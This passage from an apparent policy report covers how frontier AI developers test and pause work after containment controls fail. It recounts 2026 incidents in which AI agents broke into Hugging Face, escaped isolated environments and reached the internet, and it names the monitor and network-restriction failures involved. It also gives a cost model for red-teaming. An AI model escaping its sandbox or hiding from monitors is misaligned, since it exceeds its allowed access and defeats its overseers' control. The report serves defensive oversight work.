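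Which operations a developer should stop after a failed test depends on how the weights could get out. Pausing training leaves the weights on the same disks, so it protects them only if the developer also removes the access that training needed. If the fault is in the servers that answer customers, suspending the public service would help, whereas stopping a training run elsewhere would not. If the danger is that the model itself escapes, the developer has to stop the runs in which it can execute code or reach a network.

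Companies' policies tie such decisions to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer can put safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A failed test matters under these rules because a safeguard the developer had counted on is missing, but neither rule specifies how bad a result has to be.

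### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after controls on AI agents failed. Neither company reported a theft of weights, but the pauses are the best public examples of how developers respond when such controls fail.

| Pause | What stopped | Finding | What came before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | runs in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, and later two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Astra might have critical hacking abilities | stronger isolation, wider monitoring, a separate decision on each workload |
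| Anthropic, summer | outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence | software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, stronger isolation, new rules for outside partners |
| OpenAI, September | training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | an agent had reached the internet through a configuration error | a repair, attacks by AI agents, and repairs of what they found |

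(In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.)

A single failed control was not always the cause. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to Astra's abilities (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

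Anthropic's conditions for outside partners come closest to a test with a pass mark. Before an evaluation, the partner should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. The partner should also verify the network settings before every evaluation.

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The September escape happened just over three weeks later. NDTV Profit quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring raised an alert, but the network restriction and the automatic stop both failed. The August checks had evidently not covered the two failing together.

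OpenAI's conditions for the September pause were to validate that the gap was closed and to do more red-teaming. Its agents then escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, using previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement, which includes offline training environments.

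This re-test was much better than repeating the original escape, but OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes could still exist, as could routes that the monitors would notice too late. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and Redwood Research, which had separately found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, said they had not verified the fixes.

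### What the programme costs

No developer appears to have published the cost of testing the controls on its weights. We can roughly estimate it for the two models by assuming that a working day costs $2,000, that a red-team attack on the dangerous model takes six people eight weeks, and that one on the commercial model takes three people four weeks.

| Staff days per year | Dangerous model | Commercial model |
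|---|---|---|
| red-team attacks | 576 | 60 |
| deep reviews | 100 | 33 |
| tests of buildings | 75 | 25 |
| everything else | 47 | 10 |
| total | 798 | 128 |

The tests add up to 926 staff days a year, or about four full-time employees. More than two-thirds of that time goes to red-team attacks. Including the automated checks, the programme costs roughly $2 million a year, about what a nuclear plant paid for one test of its total leakage. If a theft of the dangerous model would cost $10 billion, the programme pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of theft by 0.02 percentage points.

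Interrupted research may well cost more than the tests. If two failures a year each keep 100 people from their work for five days, the developer loses 1,000 staff days. It can reduce this loss by preparing a restricted environment where urgent work can continue during a repair. After the July break-in, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided on the other workloads one at a time.

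The published figures for 2026 are for defences, which cost far more than tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a company that monitors $100 million worth of computing would pay another $20 million. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning. If the engineers were away for two months, they spent 25 person-years on this work, about six times what the schedule above would need in a year.
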